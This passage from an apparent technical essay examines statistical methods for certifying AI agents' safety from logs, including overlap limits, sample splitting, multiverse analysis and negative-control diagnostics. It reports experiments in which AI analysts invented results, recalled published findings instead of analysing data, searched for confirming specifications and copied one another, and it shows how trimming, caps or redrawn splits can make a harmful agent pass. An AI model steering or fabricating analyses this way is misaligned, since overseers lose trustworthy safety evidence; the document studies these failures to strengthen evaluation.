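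Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. For features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, λ equals 1 if they are independent and is larger if they are correlated.

If the logging agent runs the tests before editing a file about half the time, and propensities must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, tasks where it ran the tests and tasks where it didn't can differ by at most 0.84 standard deviations on average across 10 independent features. With 100 features the limit is 0.27, and with 1,000 it is 0.08. The two sets of tasks would have to be almost identical on most features, which is unlikely if the agent had reasons for its choices. A longer log doesn't help, because the limit applies to the agent's behaviour, however many runs are recorded.

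The inequality behind this result also limits the effective sample size. If the target agent's behaviour differs from the log by d standard deviations on each of p independent features, the effective sample size of a large log of n runs is at most about

n / (1 + pd²)

With 10,000 runs and a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations in each feature, the effective sample size is at most 5,000 with 100 features and 909 with 1,000. It can be far lower. If the features are normally distributed, it is n × exp(−pd²), where n is the number of runs, p the number of features and d the difference in each feature. That gives about 3,700 with 100 features and less than one with 1,000.

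Trimming doesn't fix the overlap problem in such a log. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases with propensities between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − a)/η, where a is the highest accuracy with which the features can predict the action. If the features can predict with 95% accuracy whether the agent runs the tests, at most half of the tasks have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. At 99% accuracy, at most a tenth do. An evaluator who counts dropped behaviour as harmful could not certify any agent this way.

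The result is not an obstacle in two cases. If many features repeat the same information, as several measures of a task's length would, λ grows with p and the limit stops tightening. If the action depends on only a few features, overlap on those is enough, since the others don't help predict the action. Neither case is guaranteed for language-model agents, whose choices may depend on any detail of a long context.

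Sometimes harm depends on the features only through a summary of them, such as whether customers use the system and whether a backup exists. The evaluator then needs overlap only on that summary, which statisticians call a prognostic score. The agents can differ sharply on the remaining features without biasing the estimate. But finding the summary requires knowing what leads to harm.

Peng Ding, who co-wrote the overlap paper, says in his textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) that the paper's result "in some sense challenges" Rubin's principle that design trumps analysis. His reason is that design concentrates on the propensity score, and overlap may fail when there are many covariates, which makes modelling the outcome more important. He adds that the theory and methods for using the weaker condition were still missing.

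### What the design data cannot show

The customer feature and the setting in the table have identical design data, including the weights and the effective sample size. Without seeing the harms, an evaluator can't use the log to learn that including one more than doubles the estimate, while including the other adds only noise. An evaluator who chose covariates to keep the effective sample size high would leave out both.

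This is a serious objection to blindness. When a log has more features than its overlap allows an evaluator to balance, a blind evaluator can choose among them only by how strongly each is related to the action. The evaluator may use the limited overlap to balance differences that don't affect harm, such as the programming language or the hour of the day, and leave out the one feature that matters. With a limit of 2%, an evaluator acting in good faith, without looking at any outcomes, could leave out the customer feature and so pass an agent whose harm rate is 2.56%.

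An evaluator who hasn't seen the safety outcomes in the log under evaluation can still use earlier evidence to choose covariates. Engineers know that a failed deployment to a customer's system usually does more harm than one to an internal system, and incident reports or the outcomes of older logs can show which circumstances were dangerous before. But a new agent may work in settings where nobody has that experience. When the evaluator is unsure whether a covariate matters, wrongly omitting it is worse than wrongly including it. Omitting a covariate that matters, such as whether the system belongs to a customer, may pass a dangerous agent, while including an irrelevant one widens the interval and may fail a safe agent.

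### Letting the outcomes choose the features

Outcome-adaptive selection uses the recorded outcomes to choose which features enter the weights. The evaluator fits a model that predicts harm, keeps the features that improve its predictions, and drops those related only to the action. A well-known version is the outcome-adaptive lasso, which Shortreed and Ertefaie proposed in 2017. A lasso is a regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. The outcome-adaptive lasso fits the propensity model with a heavier penalty on features that barely predict the outcome, so instruments tend to drop out and confounders tend to stay.

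The gain in precision can be large. In the example, dropping the setting reduces the standard error from 0.40 to 0.25 points, and an evaluator who kept it would need about 2.6 times as many runs to match that precision. Simulations by Brookhart and colleagues in 2006 suggested that balancing features that affect only the harm can also help, but this gain is usually small when harm is rare. For example, if half of deployments had a backup, and deployments went wrong 20% of the time without one and never with one, balancing on backups would reduce the variance of the deployment harm rate by only about a ninth. Most of the variation comes from which deployments without a backup happen to fail.

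The selection also has to examine harm within deployments, not only across all runs. If the other 43 harms in the log are spread evenly across the two kinds of system, about 26 or 27 of the 53 harms occurred on each, and a model of harm across all runs would leave out the customer feature, however long the log. The feature matters only within deployments, where the harm rate is 50% on customers' systems and under 6% on internal ones.

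Selecting features using the same outcomes that enter the certificate brings back the problem that blindness was meant to solve. An evaluator who sees 2.56% with a feature and 1.23% without it has a motive to call it an instrument. Even an automatic procedure can mislead, as Jin and Zubizarreta (2025) showed in *Cross-Balancing for Data-Informed Design and Efficient Analysis of Observational Studies*. They simulated a method that used all the data both to learn the features and to compute the weights. With random forests, a flexible prediction model, its confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have, although they were wider than those of a method that split the data. The problem was much smaller with a lasso, which gives more stable predictions.

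### Setting aside a planning sample

Splitting the log avoids using the same outcomes twice. The evaluator randomly selects some of the runs as a planning sample and may examine everything in it, including the harms, before fixing the specification. The evaluator then applies that specification once to the remaining runs, the analysis sample. Thomas and colleagues used the same method to tune a weight cap. Heller, Rosenbaum and Small developed it for observational studies in 2009 to decide which outcome to test.

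If the runs are independent, the harms in the planning sample carry no information about the chance variation in the analysis sample. We can therefore include them in the design data D, and the earlier proof about blind choices still applies. *Planning for Gold* (Bekerman, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding statement for tests. Whatever the planning sample contains, the chance of any false finding in the analysis sample stays within the permitted error.

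The usual complaint is that splitting wastes data. Bekerman and colleagues report that in randomised experiments, the better choice of hypotheses that splitting allows generally doesn't make up for the smaller sample. Heller, Rosenbaum and Small found splitting more promising in observational studies, where hidden bias is often a bigger threat than chance. Splitting doesn't change how much hidden bias a given design could withstand in a very large sample, and it helps the researcher find a design that withstands more.

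Bekerman and colleagues use 20% of the matched pairs for planning. For each outcome, they calculate how much hidden bias it would take to make the result insignificant. They measure this bias as Γ, where Γ = 1.5 means that an unrecorded factor could make one member of a pair up to 1.5 times as likely as the other to receive the treatment. They then predict the range in which each outcome's Γ will fall in the analysis sample, and test only the outcomes with a reasonable chance of a significant result after allowing for hidden bias. In a simulation with 200 people, 20 outcomes and five real effects, allowing for Γ = 1.5, the method found 65% of the real effects. Testing all 20 outcomes on the full sample, with a correction for the number of tests, found 58%. A researcher who knew in advance which five effects were real would have found 66% with the same split.

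They also applied it to a study of the 1998 floods in Bangladesh, with 215 matched pairs of households. The planning sample showed that several yes-or-no measures of undernutrition were probably too rare to study even in the much larger analysis sample, so they switched to continuous measures such as body mass index. Harms from AI agents may be equally rare, but an evaluator can't replace them with a more common outcome, because the certificate is about harm. Near misses and severity scores could still help in choosing features, provided the final bound is based on the harms themselves.

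The best size for the planning sample depends on the problem. In *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, Yin and Small (2026) choose it by simulation. They take real outcomes from the untreated group, add made-up effects to a random selection of them, and try every split from 1% to 99% to see which detects the most effects. They recommend giving the analysis about 60% of the pairs to avoid any false finding, and about 90% when a small proportion of false findings is acceptable. One passage in the paper assigns these shares to the planning sample, but the definition of the method and its application to second-hand smoke assign them to the analysis. The exact share matters little because splits near the best one give similar results.

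In their simulations with 1,000 outcomes and 100 pairs, splitting the sample helped when the analysis allowed for hidden bias. With no such allowance, testing every outcome on the full sample found 18.6% of the real effects, and the split version with the same protection against false findings found 16.7%. With an allowance of Γ = 1.5, the figures were 0.4% and 1.5%, so both methods missed nearly all the real effects.

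Both papers gain by using the planning sample to reduce the number of outcomes tested, so that each remaining test can be less strict. A certificate can't gain this way because it has only one outcome, fixed beforehand. For an agent log, the case for a planning sample therefore depends on whether the sample can identify the right features.

### What a planning sample costs with 53 harms

In the worked example, a 10% planning sample contains 1,000 runs and, on average, 5.3 of the 53 harms, only one of which is a harmful deployment. If the harms divide in proportion, using the other 9,000 runs instead of all 10,000 raises the standard error from 0.249 to 0.262 points and the upper bound from 1.64% to 1.66%.

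| Share set aside for planning | Expected harms in it | Expected harmful deployments in it | Chance that it has no harmful deployment | Upper bound from the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | – | 1.64% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1 | 35% | 1.66% |
| 20% | 10.6 | 2 | 11% | 1.68% |
| 40% | 21.2 | 4 | 0.6% | 1.76% |
| 50% | 26.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 1.81% |

The 10% sample raises the bound only slightly, but it contains little of the information the evaluator needs. To recognise the customer feature as a confounder, the evaluator has to see that deployments to customers' systems go wrong unusually often. The planning sample contains one such deployment on average, and there is a 59% chance that it contains none of the five harmful ones. The evaluator could easily conclude that the feature doesn't matter, which would be more dangerous than a blind evaluator's uncertainty because the conclusion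 would appear to rest on evidence. A 50% sample would be far more informative, but it would raise the bound almost as much as losing half the log. Filling the planning sample mainly with deployments doesn't avoid this increase, because deployments supply most of the evidence the bound depends on.

The random split also gives the evaluator a new choice. In about 7% of splits, the planning sample contains three or more of the ten harmful deployments, so the other runs give a bound of about 1.45% or less and the agent passes. An evaluator who redraws the split until the agent passes would need about 14 attempts on average, and could then report a planning sample, an untouched analysis sample and a single test. The evaluator therefore has to fix the split in the plan before anyone sees an outcome, preferably with a random number that an outsider supplies.

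### Cross-balancing

Jin and Zubizarreta's cross-balancing uses every run both to select features and to estimate the result, without letting a run's own outcome influence its weight. The method randomly splits the data into two halves and uses the outcomes in one half to choose or construct the features. In the other half, it looks for the least variable weights that bring the weighted average of each feature close to its average in the target population. The halves then swap roles, and the final estimate averages the weighted outcomes from both. Jin and Zubizarreta developed the method for treatment effects but say it works equally well for transferring results from one population to another, as certification from a log does.

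The guarantee holds in large samples. It requires that some combination of the chosen features approximate the true weights and another approximate the expected outcome. If the product of the two approximation errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, and some technical conditions hold, the estimate has normally distributed errors and the smallest variance theoretically possible. Because only the product matters, a good approximation of one can make up for a mediocre approximation of the other. Jin and Zubizarreta therefore recommend keeping every feature related to either the outcome or the treatment.

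They tested this advice with 1,000 cases and 100 features, only a few of which mattered much. Using both kinds of feature gave more accurate estimates and narrower intervals than balancing all 100. A lasso typically cut the list to ten features or fewer without losing accuracy. Selecting only on the treatment gave large errors and poor coverage in two of the three settings. Selecting only on the outcome did worse in the third, where it often missed two features that affected the treatment but were only weakly linked to the outcome.

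In another test, which used extreme propensities, every method's coverage got worse as the sample grew, although cross-balancing still did best. Agent logs with enormous weights resemble this test more than the easier ones.

Cross-balancing uses all 53 harms, but it chooses the features for each half from the 26 or 27 harms in the other half, about five of which are harmful deployments. Large-sample results are of little use for judging selection from five events. The recommendation to keep features related to the action is more useful here. Each half contains about 45 deployments to internal systems and 5 to customers' systems, a difference that is easy to detect, so the customer feature would be kept even if the harm data gave no information about it. The same rule would also keep the irrelevant setting, and the evaluator would have to accept the wider interval.

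With harms this rare, cross-balancing would select most features for their relation to the action, which a blind evaluator can also see. Using the outcomes would mainly add features that are weakly related to the action but strongly related to harm, if there are enough harms to detect that relation. To get this benefit without gaining a new way to steer the result, the evaluator has to fix the candidate features, the selection method and its settings, and the data split in advance, then let a program carry out the remaining steps.

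## Experiments on how far analysts can move a result

In the worked example, a few defensible choices move the upper bound from 1.64% to as little as 0.65%. The example can't show how far real analysts move a result, or whether someone checking their work would notice. Researchers study both by giving many analysts the same data and question and comparing their answers.

In the best-known study, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine didn't. The teams used 21 different sets of covariates. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, questioned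 many readers' view that these results were evidence against social science in general.

Studies like this take months of coordination. They take much less time and effort with AI analysts, which are language models that write and run their own analysis code. A researcher can also change one instruction and see how the results change. Four papers from 2026 use such analysts. None of them certifies an agent from logs, most of their questions come from social science or finance, and the instructions that steer the analysts are artificial. The papers show how far analysts' choices can move a result, but not how often evaluators of AI agents make such choices.

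### Instructions to find support

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used the football data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. Each analyst received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so disagreements couldn't come from answering different questions. The analysts ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

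The experiment also varied the persona, the part of the instructions that describes the analyst's attitude. A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output, and excluded runs with serious flaws. Some analysts had invented their results in early tests, and others had recalled the published football findings without analysing the data.

| Persona | Instruction | Share of runs excluded by the auditor |
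|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Analyse the data rigorously | 23% |
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Supportive | The hypothesis is probably true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the most supportive specification that is still defensible | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | As above, with support as the overriding goal and the instruction kept out of the report | 57% |

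The confirmation-seeking instructions closely resemble how someone could steer a certificate. They told analysts to present trimming and winsorising as standard quality control. Winsorising pulls extreme values back to a limit, much as a weight cap does.

Analysts declared the hypothesis supported more often under the strongest encouragement than under the sceptical persona, by 34 percentage points for the voter survey and 66 for the programming trial. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

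The auditor passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%). It excluded many confirmation-seeking runs for searching through specifications or overstating their conclusions. Excluding these runs narrowed the differences between personas but didn't remove them. Detection depended heavily on the model. Under the strongest encouragement, the auditor excluded 84% of runs by one Qwen model and only 32% by Claude Haiku 4.5.

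Passing the audit is therefore weak evidence that nobody steered the analysis. Suppose half of all analysts work under the neutral instruction and half under the strongest encouragement. At the average exclusion rates, 77% of the neutral group and 43% of the encouraged group pass, so about 36% of the approved analyses come from analysts who were trying to get a particular answer.

### Beliefs without instructions to search

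An evaluator who simply expects the new agent to be safe has received no such instruction. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied this milder case in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, using four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

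Each AI analyst received a short paragraph stating a belief about the question, followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but was not asked to reach a particular result. It fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds and could use all earlier results when choosing the next ten. It then picked one of the hundred as its final report. Miao and colleagues ran twenty analysts for each of two opposing beliefs on each question, producing 160 reports.

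On all four questions, the reported results leaned towards the assigned beliefs. For immigration, the two sides' estimates differed on average by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support per percentage point of immigration. A gap of 0.8 points remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years, which removed any real relationship on average. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap between researchers with opposing views was 2.8 points.

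The record of every specification shows that analysts with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on average in the first round. The gap grew over the next nine rounds as they explored different specifications, and it widened again when they chose which result to report.

The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Estimated effects tended to be negative when analysts used the number of immigrants already living in a country and positive when they used new arrivals. Analysts with pro-immigration beliefs had about twice the odds of using new arrivals. In one case, two analysts with opposing beliefs got almost the same negative estimate from a simple model. The anti-immigration analyst treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration analyst attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. Adding controls is often right, but here the decision depended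 on whether the analyst liked the estimate.

These effects are larger than the modest shifts that Bertran and colleagues found from belief alone, possibly because Miao and colleagues required a hundred specifications and showed each analyst its earlier results, which gave a belief many more chances to influence the search. The models and questions also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

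The small gap in the first round suggests that blindness to outcomes may help, because the analysts hadn't yet seen results from earlier rounds. This evidence is indirect, since no group of analysts worked blind throughout. Blindness may also look more effective for the immigration question than it would be for a certificate. An analyst can't easily tell in advance which measure of immigration will give the preferred answer, but an evaluator knows before seeing any harms that capping the weights of harmful runs can only lower the estimate.

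### What reviewers of the final report missed

Miao and colleagues also tested whether reviewers would object to the steered analyses. An AI program first checked each report and repaired faulty statistical inference. A different AI model then judged whether any remaining error made the estimate untrustworthy. The judging model saw only a structured summary of the final specification, about as detailed as a published article. Of the 160 reports, 137 (86%) passed, and the pass rates for opposing beliefs did not differ significantly.

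Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses from the same kind of summary, with three reviewers for each. In 31 of them (78%), at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. The reviewers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Miao and colleagues asked reviewers only about errors, so this does not show that reviewers are bad at recognising selection. But a reviewer may have little evidence of it. Each report described a reasonable analysis, and the summary left out the other 99 that the analyst had tried. A reviewer of the certificate in the worked example might likewise read that the evaluator dropped 100 runs because of poor overlap, which is true and follows ordinary practice. The reviewer could object to the missing 7.5% of behaviour if the report disclosed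 it, but couldn't tell whether the evaluator had dropped those runs after seeing ten harms among them.

The auditor in Bertran and colleagues' experiment had the full transcript, and it excluded confirmation-seeking runs more than twice as often as neutral ones. The two experiments used different instructions and review criteria, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of access to transcripts. Still, a certificate's reviewer should ask for the complete record of the analysis. An AI analyst can produce one automatically, but a human evaluator's record may not show that they looked at the harm data in another program or heard about it from a colleague. For human evaluators, a plan dated before anyone had access to the harm data is more useful.

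Trying many specifications and selecting among them is also becoming cheap. In the immigration experiment, a run of a hundred specifications took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price, trying the 300 combinations of trimming rules, caps and covariate sets mentioned earlier would cost about $5.

### Peer review and imitation

In most fields, reviewers also suggest changes, which might bring analysts closer together. Gao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *When AI Analysts Disagree* with 150 AI analysts, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. Their design followed an earlier study in which 164 human finance teams used the same data to test six hypotheses about trading. The AI analysts estimated yearly trends in market measures from ten years of trades in a large American share fund.

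Like the human teams, the AI analysts reached different results because of a few defensible choices. Those who measured trading volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, and those who counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. But the AI analysts tried a narrower range of methods. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none calculated relative changes from one period to the next, which 58% of the human teams had done. Gao and Xiao note that their instruction sheet may have encouraged trend lines. The choice of method also varied strongly by model family. To measure market efficiency, every Opus analyst used one type of statistic, while 87% of the Sonnet analysts used another.

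Each analyst then received written reviews from two AI reviewers and revised its work. Across analysts and hypotheses, 42% of the measures changed, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. In the next stage, the analysts read the five top-rated reports. Among analysts who used the same family of measures, the spread fell by 80–99%, mostly through imitation. To measure trading volume, 87% of those who had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those who had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches.

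Agreement among evaluators who have read each other's work is therefore poor evidence that a certificate is right. A company that wants several independent assessments of the same log has to keep the evaluators apart. With AI evaluators, this separation has to be enforced. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs without isolation, analysts found and copied each other's output.

### Running every defensible specification

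Researchers can also report the results of all defensible analyses instead of choosing one. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the decisions an analysis requires and the defensible options for each, then runs every valid combination. A specification curve shows the estimates sorted from lowest to highest and marks underneath which options produced each one, so readers can see the full range of results and which choices account for it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend these methods to researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams.

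Miao and colleagues built such a curve from the specifications their AI analysts tried on the immigration question. After review, 4,392 specifications remained, and 71% of them gave a negative effect and the rest a positive one. The range covering the middle 95% of the estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single specification, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than sampling did.

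Miao and colleagues also propose an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses somebody could have run. It is twice the share of specifications whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. If reported results were typical of these specifications, 5% of them would have m-values below 0.05. Among 897 specifications reported by human teams, 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also partly reflect methods that the AI analysts rarely tried, since about a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no AI analyst used.

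A multiverse can be badly misleading when most of its specifications share an error. The worked example has three possible caps (none, 5 or 3), two trimming rules (keep all runs, or drop those with a weight above 3 before capping) and two covariate sets (file-editing and deployment runs separate or merged), which gives twelve specifications.

| Specifications | Number | Estimated harm rate | Upper bound | Result |
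|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, nothing dropped, no cap | 1 | 1.23% | 1.64% | fail |
| Separate, nothing dropped, cap of 5 | 1 | 0.98% | 1.27% | pass |
| Separate, nothing dropped, cap of 3 | 1 | 0.78% | 0.98% | pass |
| Separate, deployments dropped, any cap | 3 | 0.52% | 0.65% | pass |
| Merged, any cap and trimming rule | 6 | 0.71% | 0.89% | pass |

The agent passes under eleven of the twelve specifications and fails under the only one that estimates the target agent's actual harm rate. That estimate has the smallest m-value in the table (2 × 1/12, or 0.17), so a reader looking for suspicious results would pick out the correct one. Counting specifications makes sense when each is a reasonable attempt at estimating the same quantity. A stricter rule, certifying the agent only if it passes under every specification, gives the right answer here.

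Gao and Xiao try to avoid this problem by judging validity before any estimate exists. In their method, one AI program lists the possible choices in a published study, and another grades each as valid, questionable or invalid and names the significance test to use. A third runs the surviving combinations, and a fourth checks the code. Applying the method to ten published studies produced 1,755 estimates. The share of specifications that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of a published finding ranged from 0% to 78%.

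When Gao and Xiao repeated the procedure with a model from another company, the two graders reached different overall verdicts on four of the ten papers, even though both had fixed their rules before seeing estimates. Three of the four disagreements came from the choice of significance test. In one paper, no specification supported the published finding under the first model's chosen test, but 38% did under the second model's. The fourth arose because the second model never proposed a control for existing trends. Without that control, 46% of specifications supported the finding, compared with 10% when every specification included it.

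One of the ten papers compared treated cases with reweighted untreated ones, and a single untreated case carried nearly all the weight in the untreated group. Limiting that weight reduced the estimated effect to about 70–90% of its original size. Of 192 specifications, 91 still supported the finding, but their agreement came from a shared flaw, as 90 of the 91 also showed an apparent effect before the treatment had taken place.

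### Decisions that a fixed list misses

A multiverse analysis covers only the decisions that someone listed. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, instead reconstruct the decisions from the analysts' code. Their system, also called ForkSCOPE, uses language models to classify each line of a script by whether it makes an analytic decision, and links each decision to any sentence in the report that describes it.

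The system then groups decisions from different scripts. Two decisions count as the same option if swapping them would leave the analysis unchanged, even if the analysts worded them differently. Two options belong to the same fork, a set of rival answers to one question, if a competent analyst couldn't use both in a single script. The person running the system reviews uncertain cases.

Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' football analyses and 19 scripts from the original human teams. They found 777 options at 317 forks, though repeated runs on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks, with most of the variation in rarely used ones. They called 17 forks pivotal because at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and the analysts were divided there. The choice of standard-error method had the strongest association with whether an analyst declared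 the hypothesis supported. The corresponding decision for a certificate is which confidence bound to use, and a plan about trimming, caps and covariates could easily omit it.

Fixed lists missed many of these decisions. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the decisions in the same 204 analyses and three others into 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 items fit none of the categories. About 60% of the decision points that analysts reached most often in ForkSCOPE's chart had no counterpart in the earlier list. For example, some analysts had searched through specifications outside the code they submitted, which the list didn't cover.

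Written reports were also incomplete. Reading only the text recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Balaji and colleagues estimate that the reports never mentioned 7–9% of the decisions, although changing the model that read the reports roughly doubled this figure in one comparison.

ForkSCOPE's display shows which forks are most strongly associated with the result but hides the direction in which each option moves it. Balaji and colleagues hid the directions so that users would judge each option on its merits instead of looking for options that give the answer they prefer. The same display could help an evaluator discuss a disputed covariate with colleagues after some of them have seen the harms.

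The evidence from ForkSCOPE comes from one data set, but analyzing agent logs also involves many decisions that a plan might miss, such as what to do with duplicate runs, missing propensities and runs that a monitor stopped. A plan written as a program settles more of these decisions than a written description, because the program can't run until somebody has chosen how to handle each case.

Bertran and colleagues also suggest a way to test a written plan. They gave AI analysts one human team's documented specification for analyzing the football data and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the human team's own, so the details missing from the specification made little difference. An evaluator could give a certification plan and the design data to several AI analysts and compare which runs they keep and what weights they calculate. Differences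 would reveal gaps in the plan before anyone sees the data on harms. The analysts should run on models from different companies, since analysts running on similar models may all fill a gap in the same way.

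## Tests of preset diagnostics against questions with known answers

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare, so the experiments with AI analysts can't show which analysts were right. Testing whether preset diagnostics lead to more accurate answers requires questions with known answers. Li's benchmark of weight caps used simulated outcomes. Drug-safety researchers have used real health records, and either tested for effects that can't exist or compared their estimates with randomised trials.

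### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can neither cause nor prevent. *Principles of Large-scale Evidence Generation and Evaluation across a Network of Databases* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ingrown nails in patients taking one of two blood-pressure drugs, amlodipine or lisinopril. Neither drug is thought to affect nails, so the true hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, is 1. But ingrown nails are more common in older people. If doctors prefer one of the drugs for older patients, an analysis that doesn't account for age will make that drug appear to cause ingrown nails.

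Researchers can also test exposures that can't cause the outcome. Schuemie's *Method Validity* describes a study of childhood diseases and multiple sclerosis that included broken arms, concussion and tonsillectomy as controls. Two of the three were statistically significantly associated with multiple sclerosis, which suggests the study was biased.

A useful control has to be common enough to measure and susceptible to bias. The last digit of a social security number is useless as a control because nothing confounds it. Some researchers want each control to have the same confounding as the question under study. Schuemie thinks that confounding can't be known and aims for 50 to 100 varied controls, assuming that together they cover the biases that matter.

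The spread of the control estimates measures systematic error, the error that would remain in an infinitely large sample. Write θ̂ᵢ for the logarithm of the hazard ratio estimated for control i, τᵢ for its standard error and βᵢ for its bias. The true value is 0, so the model is

βᵢ ~ N(μ, σ²) and θ̂ᵢ ~ N(βᵢ, τᵢ²)

The researcher finds the μ and σ that best fit the estimates. The expected absolute systematic error, or EASE, is the average absolute value of β under the fitted distribution. When μ is 0, it equals σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. In that case, an EASE of 0.25 means that bias alone would put the hazard ratio of a harmless drug between 0.54 and 1.85 in 95% of cases.

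### The LEGEND rules and the decision to unblind

Schuemie and colleagues wrote ten rules, known as LEGEND, for large drug studies. Researchers choose all the treatments and outcomes beforehand. For example, ten drugs and twenty outcomes give 1,800 questions, one for each outcome and ordered pair of drugs. They publish the protocol and code before running any analysis, apply one systematic procedure to every question, and release every result. They also put control questions through the same procedure.

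Because negative controls can't show whether a method misses real effects, LEGEND adds synthetic positive controls. Researchers add simulated events to the records of patients taking one of the drugs, mostly those whose recorded features already put them at higher risk. This preserves the confounding from recorded features, which random additions would dilute, but it can't reproduce confounding from unrecorded ones. An evaluator who adds made-up harms to an agent log, as suggested earlier, should likewise add them mostly where recorded features already predict higher risk.

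The companion paper *Large-scale evidence generation and evaluation across a network of databases (LEGEND)* tested the rules on blood-pressure drugs. The 95% intervals contained the true value 95.7% of the time, and the results were consistent with pooled randomised trials in 28 of 30 comparisons. A later protocol for diabetes drugs, *Large-scale evidence generation and evaluation across a network of databases* (Khera, Schuemie and colleagues, 2022), trims using design data: it uses balance and overlap to help decide whether to exclude patients with conditions such as heart failure or cancer.

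LEGEND prevents selective reporting by releasing everything. Conover, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Objective study validity diagnostics*, add a rule that researchers must either interpret the diagnostics before seeing any results or unblind only the results of analyses that pass preset thresholds. They object that researchers often report balance but rarely set a threshold for it in advance, so they can excuse a failed check when the result is exciting enough. If researchers unblind only the analyses that pass, a failed analysis gives no answer, much like the verdict "inconclusive" for a certificate.

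### 11,716 questions where the right answer was no effect

Conover and colleagues tested this idea on comparisons of blood-pressure drugs from nine databases in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They had 11,716 analyses of negative controls, each combining two drugs, an outcome and a database, and applied five thresholds:

- **Covariate balance.** The standardised difference is the gap between two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The largest one, over all recorded features, must be below 0.10.
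- **Overlap, which they call empirical equipoise.** More than half of the patients must have a preference score between 0.3 and 0.7. This score F adjusts the propensity S for the share P of patients who take the first drug: F/(1 − F) = [S/(1 − S)] / [P/(1 − P)].
- **Generalisability.** The largest standardised difference between the patients analysed and the patients the question is about must be below 0.25.
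- **Power.** The data must be able to reveal a tenfold difference in risk, or a smaller one.
- **Systematic error.** EASE must be below 0.25.

Conover and colleagues computed the last threshold from LEGEND's original, more strictly chosen controls and measured the remaining error on a broader set, because using the same controls for both would have been circular.

| Threshold applied | Analyses that pass | EASE among them | 95% intervals that wrongly exclude "no effect" |
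|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,716 (100%) | 0.38 | 15.2% |
| Power | 11,233 (95.9%) | 0.38 | 15.7% |
| Generalisability | 4,942 (42.2%) | 0.37 | 13.9% |
| Systematic error | 9,718 (82.9%) | 0.35 | 14.3% |
| Covariate balance | 4,923 (42.0%) | 0.28 | 11.0% |
| Overlap | 2,792 (23.8%) | 0.02 | 4.7% |
| All five | 1,633 (13.9%) | 0.00 | 3.9% |

An EASE of zero means that the 1,633 estimates varied no more than chance would explain, so the best-fitting spread of biases was zero. Some of the estimates could still have been biased.

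Nearly all of the improvement came from the overlap threshold, which is computed without outcomes. The threshold that used control outcomes helped little by itself. This is the best evidence so far that diagnostics computed from design data can identify untrustworthy analyses. A looser overlap threshold, which required only a tenth of patients to be in the middle range, barely helped, leaving EASE at 0.33.

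The thresholds selected comparisons in which doctors gave either drug to similar patients, where there is less bias to begin with, but they didn't make any individual estimate more accurate. They also rejected 86% of the analyses, and the figures in the table imply that about 83% of the rejected intervals contained the right answer. Conover and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that the most effective diagnostics exclude many potentially valid studies.

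Because every true effect was zero, the test couldn't measure how often the method misses real effects. It also couldn't test the generalisability threshold fairly, since dropping patients doesn't change the answer when the drug has no effect on anyone.

Three of the six authors, Conover, Ryan and Schuemie, are employees and shareholders of the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson. Another, Marc Suchard, receives grants and contracts from the company and from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies benefit when regulators trust studies based on health records. The software is open source and the databases are available under licence, so other researchers can check the results.

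The study also doesn't measure the effect of blinding researchers to the results. Conover and colleagues applied the thresholds to completed analyses, and anyone who had seen the results but applied the same thresholds honestly would have kept the same 1,633 analyses. Blinding helps only if researchers who saw the results would change the thresholds or redesign the analysis. Testing this would require two groups of analysts using the same diagnostics, with only one group able to see the results.

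### The same thresholds applied to the example log

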